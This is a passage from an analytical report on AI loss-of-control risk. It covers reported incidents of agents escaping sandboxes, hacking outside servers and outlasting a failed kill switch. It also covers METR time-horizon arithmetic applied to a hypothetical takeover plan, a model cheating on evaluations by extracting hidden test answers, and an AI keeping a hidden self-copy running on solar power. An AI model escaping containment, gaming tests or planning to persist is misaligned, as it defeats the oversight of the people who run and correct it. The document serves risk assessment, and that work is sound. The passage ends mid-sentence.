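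The 20 September incident did the least damage. During a training run, an agent based on an internal OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to work in, and contacted an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that OpenAI had already upgraded its security after what happened in July. According to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes this as a kill switch failure.

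Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff should respond to its most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert was one of these, the two-hour response took about four times as long as the rule allows.

### The wider count

These are only the cases with enough public detail to examine. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting them, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Meta has also said that its systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). By early November, Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) had listed an altered third-party database among the results of such incidents.

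The largest figure comes from California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", but had made only 27 such incidents public. No court has tested these claims. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and it is hard to say how many would count as a loss of control under a stricter definition. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. In a longer reply, reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

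Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents by 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells protection against such incidents, so it has an interest in a long list, but padding the list would not explain why the disclosures give so little detail.

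Not everything in the news belongs on such a list. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that an agent attacked the AI company Perplexity for two weeks in late October and early November without getting in, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. Reporters called the agent autonomous, and it did work almost entirely on its own, but it was doing what the person who launched it evidently wanted. That makes the attack a case of misuse, which is a serious problem but has a different remedy. The Vanguard USA also mentions an October claim by the AI company Cohere that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. The claim comes from a competitor and concerns an attempt, so it shouldn't carry much weight without more detail.

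### Which threshold each case crossed

In most of these cases, people ended the agent's unauthorised actions fairly quickly after the operators discovered the problem. Several cases look worse if we count from the agent's first forbidden act, so the answer depends on which starting point we use.

| Case | What the agents reached | Outcome | Threshold, counting from discovery | Threshold, counting from the first act |
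|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own research systems | Many runs finished by themselves; OpenAI began ending the rest on 19 July | Unauthorised action | Loss of control for about eight days |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic found the runs in its records in late July | Unauthorised action | Loss of control, with repairs delayed by roughly three months |
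| AI Security Institute, 25–28 July | Real people and organisations, though the attempts failed | The institute contained it about an hour after discovery | Unauthorised action | Borderline |
| Medicare portal | Non-public files | No sign of access to patient records | Unauthorised action | Unclear |
| Training run, 20 September | An outside chatbot | The run allegedly continued for two hours after detection | Borderline | Borderline |
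| Perplexity, October–November | Nothing at Perplexity; credentials at two other companies in related attacks | Perplexity blocked it | None (misuse) | None (misuse) |

In the Hugging Face case, even counting from discovery favours OpenAI, because the count starts on 19 July, although staff had seen parts of the problem in May and June and let the work continue. OpenAI arguably had the means to stop its agents throughout and did not use them. Whether OpenAI lost control or failed to exercise it makes little difference to the company whose servers the agents are in.

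The September case had trivial consequences, but it is the only one in which the operator knew almost at once and the activity still continued. That makes it better evidence than the July case about whether operators can stop an agent. Severity and control also need separate judgements, because an agent can do great damage in a minute while its operator is watching, or run outside its operator's control for a week and do none.

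A run's effects can continue after it ends. Axios reports that in a separate test on 19 July, a different OpenAI model used material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. Scientific American also reports that agents in the British tests left accounts and materials where later agents could reuse them. These leftovers matter because the definition of loss of control includes results that nobody can promptly undo. So far, operators seem to have been able to clear them up once they knew where to look.

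None of these cases comes near takeover.

### Badly run tests

Many people attribute this record to human error. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In July, Fortune (2026) gave a gentler account, saying that the AI was just completing a task and had no malicious intent.

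There is good evidence for this. OpenAI had monitoring that reads models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests, and it had given agents tasks that may have been impossible. The British institute had itself allowed access to the internet. After the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the set-up and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. If that result holds up, the July behaviour is much weaker evidence about the agents people use at work than about the same models with their protections removed.

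OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is somewhat less convincing because OpenAI checked the monitors against the same incident it had used to tune them. The events of September were a fairer test of the new arrangements, which detected the problem but failed to stop it.

The sceptics' account explains why the agents had the opportunity, but not why so many took it. Fortune's suggestion that the AI did not know it was hacking also became hard to maintain in August, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published reasoning in which agents described the activity as unauthorised or unethical. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Training appears to be part of the cause, since some models had received rewards after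 probing and exploiting their environment, which would tend to reinforce the habit. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior", a phrase that falls between malice and innocence and presumably refers to a genie granting a wish by means the wisher never wanted.

The other, more basic weakness is that people operate AI systems amid misconfigured tests, ignored alarms and colleagues who don't talk to each other. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a specialist government institute all reported trouble within a few weeks, and they presumably know more about the subject than most of their customers do. A system that stays under control only when nobody makes a mistake won't stay under control in practice. California's case supports this, since the state blames OpenAI's people entirely and still regards the result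 as a danger to the public.

The human errors still matter to what happens next, because people can correct them. In July, about eight days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's first attempt to stop it, while in September the delay was a little over two hours. That comparison gives some support to Yann LeCun's expectation that developers will fix faults as they appear, although one small escape by one agent is weak evidence for it. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. Smaller warnings have followed, so the most pessimistic reading of her statement has not come true yet.

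### The Safety Report's verdict

In July, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. Five months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report* had judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Did the attack show that this judgment was wrong?

The OpenAI incident was not a loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI regained control in July by ending runs on its own machines. The clean-up was expensive and held up its research, but nobody had to shut down anything the public relies on. A looser definition, like the one in the European code of practice, could well cover the same events.

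The July attack also changes the assessment of the Safety Report's three conditions for losing control: capability, propensity and opportunity. There is now good evidence of propensity, at least in models under test conditions, and plenty of evidence that operators will supply the opportunity. But the agents in July lacked the capability to carry on without the operator. They depended on runs that OpenAI had started and could end, and the attack shrank when those runs finished. In the AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication skills in controlled settings, success rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. A long campaign outside the operator's machines would also require an agent to carry out long plans reliably, which is a separate skill.

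OpenAI has changed its own assessment, writing in August that "today's model capabilities present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". This does not necessarily contradict the February verdict, because OpenAI does not define the term and its models had improved since then. Elsewhere in the same post, it uses "real loss of control" for something that rising capabilities could allow, which suggests that it did not regard what happened in July as a full-scale loss of control. It would be reasonable to treat the statement as a revision by a well-informed source, though a company explaining a security failure may prefer to stress how powerful its models are.

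Anthropic has also revised its own risk rating, from "very low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5 to "low" in the one for Claude Opus 5.5. System cards are the documents in which it publishes its safety assessments. These labels don't show how large the change was. OpenAI said in August that its forthcoming Astra-class models might have critical cyber capabilities, but that rating describes what a model could do to other people's computers, not how likely OpenAI is to lose control of the model.

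### What would show that control had gone

The most direct evidence that control is being lost would be an AI system that stayed active after its operator ordered it to stop. For example, an agent might keep running on machines its operator does not own, or restart after several attempts to remove it. Evidence that an agent had disabled its monitoring or stop mechanism, rather than only escaped a sandbox, would be nearly as direct. More reports of break-ins, however many, would not settle the question.

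Failing that, the most important facts are when the forbidden activity began, when someone first noticed it, when someone ordered it stopped and when it ended. Developers would have to say in advance how quickly they expect to stop a run, as OpenAI has done for its worst alerts. Otherwise they could call any response prompt afterwards. Loss of control in the Safety Report's stronger sense would also require evidence of how disruptive it was to regain control. Having to take down hospital networks or cloud services to get rid of an agent would qualify, but a company spending two weeks hardening its servers would not.

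Outsiders also need to see the logs, and the Hugging Face inquiry shows how limited their view can be. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as the joint report, says the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. Those are close to the questions one would ask to find out who was in control. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

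The Decoder reports that METR would like future investigators to establish several things, including which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, whether the agent took steps to deceive people and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Given that delay and Manifold's median of 70 days before the public hears anything, evidence of a quiet loss of control would probably arrive well after the event.

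Developers could produce evidence that they still have control without waiting for an accident. They could run a capable agent in a sealed test, order a stop without warning their own staff, and have an outside body time the shutdown and check that nothing is still running. On 20 September OpenAI's alarm went off within minutes, but its automatic stop did not work. If both worked in repeated drills on the strongest models, that would be a good reason to worry less.

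## Check how reliably present systems carry out long plans

To gain power over people, an AI that escaped its operators' control would still have to find money and computers, evade the people trying to remove it, and recover from setbacks, perhaps for months. Present agents can do impressive work on their own, but they fail often, especially on longer tasks. If that brittleness is severe and lasting, an early loss of control is much less likely to lead to a takeover.

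### How METR fits a time horizon

The best-known measure of how reliably AI systems complete long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

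A two-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so a model with that horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

The 80% horizon is much shorter because success falls gradually as tasks lengthen. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the curves relating success to task length have an average slope of about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. The odds are even at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon. Raising them that far takes about 2.3 halvings of the task's length, which makes the 80% horizon roughly five times shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found the same ratio.

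METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in the spring of 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. One later article gives the 80% figure as 4 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite had too few tasks of that length. The estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

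The human times are uncertain too, so the horizons are much less certain than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could really be 7 or 37 hours.

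METR has since extended the suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report new measurements and say in the title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The article relies on a report in The Information, so this third-hand account deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the earlier trend.

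### The arithmetic of a long plan

Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon has to carry out a plan that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. The simplest assumption is that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute the work would take a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that this assumption fitted METR's early data well. It gives the agent a 50% chance of getting through each 16-hour stretch, so the chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

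Software can make many attempts, so a low chance of success on each one is less reassuring than it looks. If 700 copies each made an independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (1 − 0.5^10)^700, or about 50%.

However, failed attempts may attract attention. Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, and exposure ends it. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of succeeding before exposure is *p* / (*p* + 0.01 × (1 − *p*)). When *p* is 0.1%, this is about 9%, and more copies would not raise it, because each attempt is about ten times as likely to expose the plan as to succeed.

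This would be a strong argument against a near-term takeover if the failure rate were constant. But at a constant rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success should have a horizon of a little over 5 hours at 80%, and Mythos Preview's was about 3. It does worse on short tasks than a constant rate with the same 50% horizon would predict, which suggests that it does better on very long ones.

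Ord has changed his mind about this. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data in which the rate of failure falls as a task proceeds. It uses a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*. A *k* of 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a *k* below 1 gives a falling one. Every model came out below 1, and most were near 0.6. (This is a different quantity from the slope of 0.6 in METR's curves.) Applied to the same 160-hour plan, the three curves give very different answers:

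| Assumption, with a 16-hour horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% | One attempt succeeds | Success before exposure, at 1% risk per failure | Same, at 10% risk per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 h 9 min | 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| Falling failure rate, *k* = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 6% | 87% | 40% |
| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | 3 h 14 min | 12% | 93% | 58% |

Choosing a different curve changes the 9% to 87% or 93%, even though the agent's 50% horizon stays the same. The larger numbers aren't reliable either, because they come from extending a curve ten times past the point where METR's measurements stopped being reliable. Ord says that the logistic curve fits slightly better, that he slightly prefers the Weibull on other grounds, and that the data can't settle which is right. At 99% reliability, the horizons the two curves predict differ by a factor of 20. A tiny probability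 quoted for a long plan therefore mostly reflects the choice of curve.

People's success rates seem to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. Ord gives the human value of *k* as about 0.37. At that value, a person with the same 16-hour horizon would complete the 160-hour plan about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the agent. This is some evidence that agents are brittle in a way that the 50% horizon doesn't measure.

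### Attempts that fail together, and errors that agents repair

The assumption that attempts are independent is also wrong, and this error exaggerates the danger. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running a thousand more copies would not help with the tasks it always fails.

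In the extreme case, where an agent either always succeeds at a given plan or always fails, 700 attempts have the same chance of success as one, which is 0.1% on the constant-rate model and 12% on METR's curve. Attempts by real agents fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Copies of one model share blind spots, but they can also take different routes or pass on what they learn, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did on their message board.

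The constant-rate model also treats the first failure as final, although an agent can often recover by running a program, reading the error message and fixing the mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons largely to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Recovering from mistakes could be why the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The rate could also fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent that has got most of the way through a task is probably working on one it can do, so the average failure rate would fall even if the agent never repaired a mistake.

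An agent can fix a mistake only if it finds out in time. When it writes code, the compiler reports errors immediately and the agent can try again as often as it needs to. A plan to seize power could include steps where neither is true. If the agent bribes an official who then goes to the police, the official won't tell the agent, and it can't redo the conversation.

Finally, the 16-hour figure is becoming outdated. If Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, the constant-rate model gives it a 6% chance of completing the 160-hour plan, instead of 0.1%. METR's curve gives it 23%. The increase from 16 to 40 hours is only one and a third doublings, or about five months' progress at the reported rate. So even someone who accepts the most reassuring model should expect its estimates to stop being reassuring soon.

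### What happens in real work

These calculations all use METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do noticeably worse on tasks that have neither.

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reported in September that, under human direction, the company's agents could now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention, so a task can count as an agent's success even if the agent would have failed alone.

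OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update in November estimated that agents' success rate on unassisted work rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Work that appears complete can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

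A curve like METR's, fitted to OpenAI's two results for each month with the middle of each band as the task length, gives a 50% horizon for unassisted work of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These estimates are crude because each curve has only two points, and changing one of the March figures by a single percentage point moves the 80% result by several minutes. Still, they suggest that agents became much more likely to complete hard tasks some of the time, but only a little better at completing easier ones reliably.

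*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's monthly data. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, the article puts the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI at about 16 minutes. It puts Google's at about nine minutes. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. According to the article, the gap is growing.

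Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, whereas an expert who knows the project might need as little as a tenth of the time. An agent that finishes a "ten-hour" METR task may therefore be doing what an OpenAI researcher would call an hour's work. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark result is still three or four times what agents achieve in practice, presumably because practical work has vague goals and no automatic scorer.

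METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

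Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, which most outsiders would have expected to be the difficult part, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went much the same way, though two papers are a small sample.

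Agents have also struggled with ordinary office software. OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well they operate a computer, launched with a full-completion score of 20.6%. The date of a launch score matters, however, because such scores often go out of date within months.

### How quickly particular weaknesses disappear

The most dramatic recent gain is on ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Its makers designed it to identify systems that cannot cope with novelty, and people can solve all of the environments. When the test launched in March 2026, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. In September, less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard set-up.

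Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra reached 99.9% when it ran inside a different harness, the software that manages a model's memory and actions. Better software around an unchanged model thus removed nearly all of the remaining failures, which is less reassuring for anyone worried about what agents can do. The usual complaint that the higher score flatters Astra is fair when comparing companies. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. This fits the evidence from OpenAI, where people still had to help the agents.

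Hacking is closer to what a takeover would involve. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. If every step was equally likely to fail and any failure ended the run, reliability per step rose from about 96.3% to 98.4%. Under those assumptions, a gain of about two percentage points per step was enough to double the rate of complete success.

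Ten runs are too few to be sure that the newer version was better, and a simulated company doesn't respond as a real one could, for example by calling the police. But agents can complete long plans some of the time when the goal is clear and each step gives quick feedback, so it is no longer true that AI can't carry out a plan of more than a few steps.

### The argument that capability is not reliability

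Several critics of AI forecasts have based their case on this kind of evidence, though they explain it differently.

Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples but break down on unfamiliar ones. In his view, more training data widens the range of cases a system can handle but doesn't remove the problem, so a system can perform impressively in a demonstration and still make a foolish mistake on an unusual case. He thinks reliable AI will need different methods that work with explicit rules and facts.

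Yann LeCun has made a more mathematical argument that language models are the wrong foundation for systems that have to plan. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has some chance *e* of taking the answer outside the range of correct ones, and the model can't get back, then an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This is the same reasoning as Ord's constant failure rate.

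Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, distinguish between what a model can do sometimes and what it does consistently. An AI travel agent that books the right flight nine times in ten is impressive, but nobody would want a product that unreliable. Without assuming any barrier in principle, they argue that a benchmark result is weak evidence about deployment, and that closing the gap between the two takes longer than the benchmark suggests. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's more creative tests were a welcome change, and that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

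Such arguments have a mixed record. Marcus's example of the trophies and Pinker's of the person alive in the morning and the evening were specific questions with known answers, and later models answered them. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared. LeCun's formula is mathematically correct, but its assumption that a model can't recover from an error has not held up. Systems that still produce their output one piece at a time have progressed from tasks of minutes to tasks of many hours.

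Even people who expected fast progress have guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. By March she was calling her forecast much too conservative, and judging by the figure for Astra, the longest horizon will end the year near the top of her range.

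On the other hand, success on tidy tasks has so far not carried over fully to messy ones, as predicted. METR found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks, and OpenAI and METR both found the same in late 2026 with far stronger models. Forecasters on the other side have overestimated what agents can do. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the fast scenario in *AI 2027* overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can now do by more than a hundredfold, though its forecasters had warned that benchmark times and real times might differ widely.

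So it is unwise to assume that AI will keep failing at a particular task, especially one a computer can score. It is much safer to assume that an agent will do worse at a real job than its test results imply. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument is therefore the strongest, because it needs only the second assumption. But it gives little basis for predicting how bad the remaining failures will be in 2029. If the gap between tests and practice stayed at a factor of 30 while both kept doubling every four months, practice would be about 20 months behind the tests, which leaves little time to prepare.

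### Whether brittleness makes AI safer

Brittleness makes accidents more likely. An agent that misreads its instructions or loses track of where it is can do harm without any hostile aim, as when Anthropic's models mistook real companies for practice targets. Opportunities for such accidents are also increasing. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, so its staff cannot have been watching all of it closely. If only one task in 10,000 went badly wrong, a company that ran a million tasks would have a hundred accidents.

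Unlike an accident, which can happen at any step, a deliberate takeover has to get nearly all its important steps right. It would also combine most of the conditions under which agents now do badly. Nobody has carried out such a plan, so there are no examples to learn from. Feedback would be slow and often misleading, and people would be changing their behaviour to defeat the plan. An agent whose 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks is about 15 minutes seems unlikely to succeed under those conditions.

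Failed attempts would also give people a warning. In the constant-rate example, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time, and otherwise somebody discovers the plan first. A clumsy takeover attempt would probably teach people more about the danger than any number of tests, if someone recognised it as one. That recognition is far from certain, and a warning protects people only if they then stop the agent. OpenAI staff received an alarm in June and allowed the test that led to the July attack to continue.

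Brittle AI systems could also do harm through projects that divide into many short tasks. METR notes that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. An AI stealing passwords from a thousand companies can treat each one as a separate task, and a 5% success rate would still yield passwords from about fifty. Governing a country or holding off a military response is harder to divide this way, because each move depends on how the other side reacted to the last one. Brittleness therefore protects better against takeover than against widespread theft and sabotage.

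Low scores can also mislead when they come from disobedience. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on that set-up. In one task the model packaged exploits into its submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR could not give a firm time horizon because the result depended heavily on how it treated such cases. Counting them as failures makes the model look less capable, but getting round restrictions to reach a goal is the skill that matters for loss of control. A model can therefore be unreliable at its assigned work and still be rather good at evading human control.

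Brittle AI can also help build less brittle AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR found Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of that came from people who used models as research assistants and remained in charge of the process. An assistant that needs correcting every hour can still save a researcher a lot of time. METR also reported some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

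How long the protection lasts depends on which trend continues. Suppose a takeover needs an agent that can do work that would take an expert 160 hours, with 80% reliability. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, agents would need a 600-fold increase, or a little over nine doublings. They would get there in the summer of 2029 at METR's reported rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2032 at the older rate of seven months. If the 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as OpenAI's March and October figures imply, they would get there in about 2041.

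Both the requirement and the starting point are debatable, and 160 hours may be far too little for a takeover. But for someone who expects the first trend, brittleness is a reason to doubt a takeover in 2027 or 2028, and only a weak reason to doubt one in 2030. Someone who expects the last trend can doubt a takeover throughout the period for the same reason. METR thinks horizons at high reliability will follow much the same trend as its 50% and 80% figures, but in OpenAI's data on real work they appear not to have done so. If OpenAI keeps publishing these figures, another year of them would do more to settle the question than another benchmark record.

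## Check what AI systems need people to keep running

Even an agent reliable enough to carry out a long plan would run on machines that people power, cool and repair. How long those machines would last without people is largely an engineering question, and rough estimates exist.

Suppose everyone stopped work at noon today, leaving all the machines undamaged and no robots ready to take over. Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's AI company runs in Memphis, would be a good test case. Epoch AI, a research institute, ranked it the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 and estimated its capacity at 946 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

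A real catastrophe would probably destroy equipment as well, so the machines would fail sooner than in this thought experiment. But workers would rarely disappear all at once. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had control-room staff live on site so that the pandemic would not leave it without operators. Survivors of a slow catastrophe might do the same, which would keep the machines running longer.

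### Power and cooling

A power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Automatic controls handle small mismatches, but people decide which plants to run, bring in reserves and reroute power when a line fails. Nobody has tested a large grid without its operators. The closest case is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which the American and Canadian governments investigated together. At 2:14 p.m., alarm software failed in the control room of an Ohio utility, and the operators did not notice. Power lines then sagged into trees that the utility had not trimmed, and other lines took on the extra load until they failed too. By 4:13 p.m., about 50 million people had lost power. A less heavily loaded grid would have lasted longer, but the blackout shows how much a grid depends on people monitoring it.

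AI data centres make it harder to balance supply and demand on the grid. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training a language model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. When all the chips paused or resumed together, the site's power demand could change by tens of megawatts at once. Colossus 2 is many times larger, so a crash in its own software could disturb the grid that feeds it.

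Power stations would also run short of fuel at different times. A coal plant may have months of coal piled outside, but the bunkers that feed its boilers hold perhaps a day's supply, and someone has to drive the bulldozer that moves the coal. Gas plants depend on pipeline pressure, which depends on compressor stations and wells. A nuclear plant refuels only every 18 to 24 months, but it shuts down automatically if the grid around it collapses. Hydroelectric stations would probably last longest, but they could supply Colossus 2 only if the power lines to it stayed up.

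When the grid fails, a typical data centre switches to batteries, which last for minutes, while its diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires enough fuel on site for 12 hours, and many operators keep more. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 946 MW for 12 hours would take about 2.8 million litres, or some 80 road tankers. After that the site would need about 160 tankers a day, with drivers to deliver the fuel and refineries to produce it. Training sites may well have less backup, because a training run can stop and resume from a saved copy. A site with its own gas turbines could last longer, until the pipeline pressure dropped or a fault tripped the turbines and nobody was there to restart them.

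Cooling could fail even if the power stayed on. Tightly packed chips overheat within minutes if the coolant stops moving, and automatic controls then slow them down or switch them off. Many data centres also cool by evaporating water, so they depend on a water utility, which needs its own pumps and chemical deliveries. Storage tanks might supply enough water for hours or days. Over the following weeks, scale and bacteria would build up in untreated water and clog the equipment.

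Without people to run it, Colossus 2 would probably shut down within days or, with luck, a few weeks. This is a rough guess because nobody designs data centres to run without staff.

A small installation could run much longer without people. A server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, which a field of solar panels and a bank of batteries could supply without fuel deliveries. An AI that planned ahead might therefore keep a copy of itself running long after the large sites had failed. The copy would have a tiny fraction of their computing power and could run only as long as its hardware lasted.

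### Worn-out chips and broken links

The best-known failure rate for AI chips comes from Meta's Llama 3 training run. In 54 days, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the run, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from the high-bandwidth memory attached to them. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, turned these two counts into an annual failure rate of about 9%:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%

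If that rate stayed constant and nobody replaced any chips, the share still working after *t* years would be 0.91^*t*, or about 75% after three years and 52% after seven. (Shilov's three-year figure, a loss of 27%, comes from adding the annual rates instead of compounding them.) Colossus 2 would therefore lose power years before it lost half its chips.

But the 9% figure counts interruptions, many of which leave the chip usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes failures after which training can resume on the same hardware from those that require someone or something to reset, repair or replace it. It cites two very different measurements of how common the first kind is. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs found that restarting could resolve 73%.

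*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data from Meta, where a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 0.105 interruptions per GPU per year. Faulty GPU compute and GPU memory caused 30% of the interruptions, so the rate comparable to Shilov's 9% is about 3.2% a year.

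The assumptions make a large difference over seven years:

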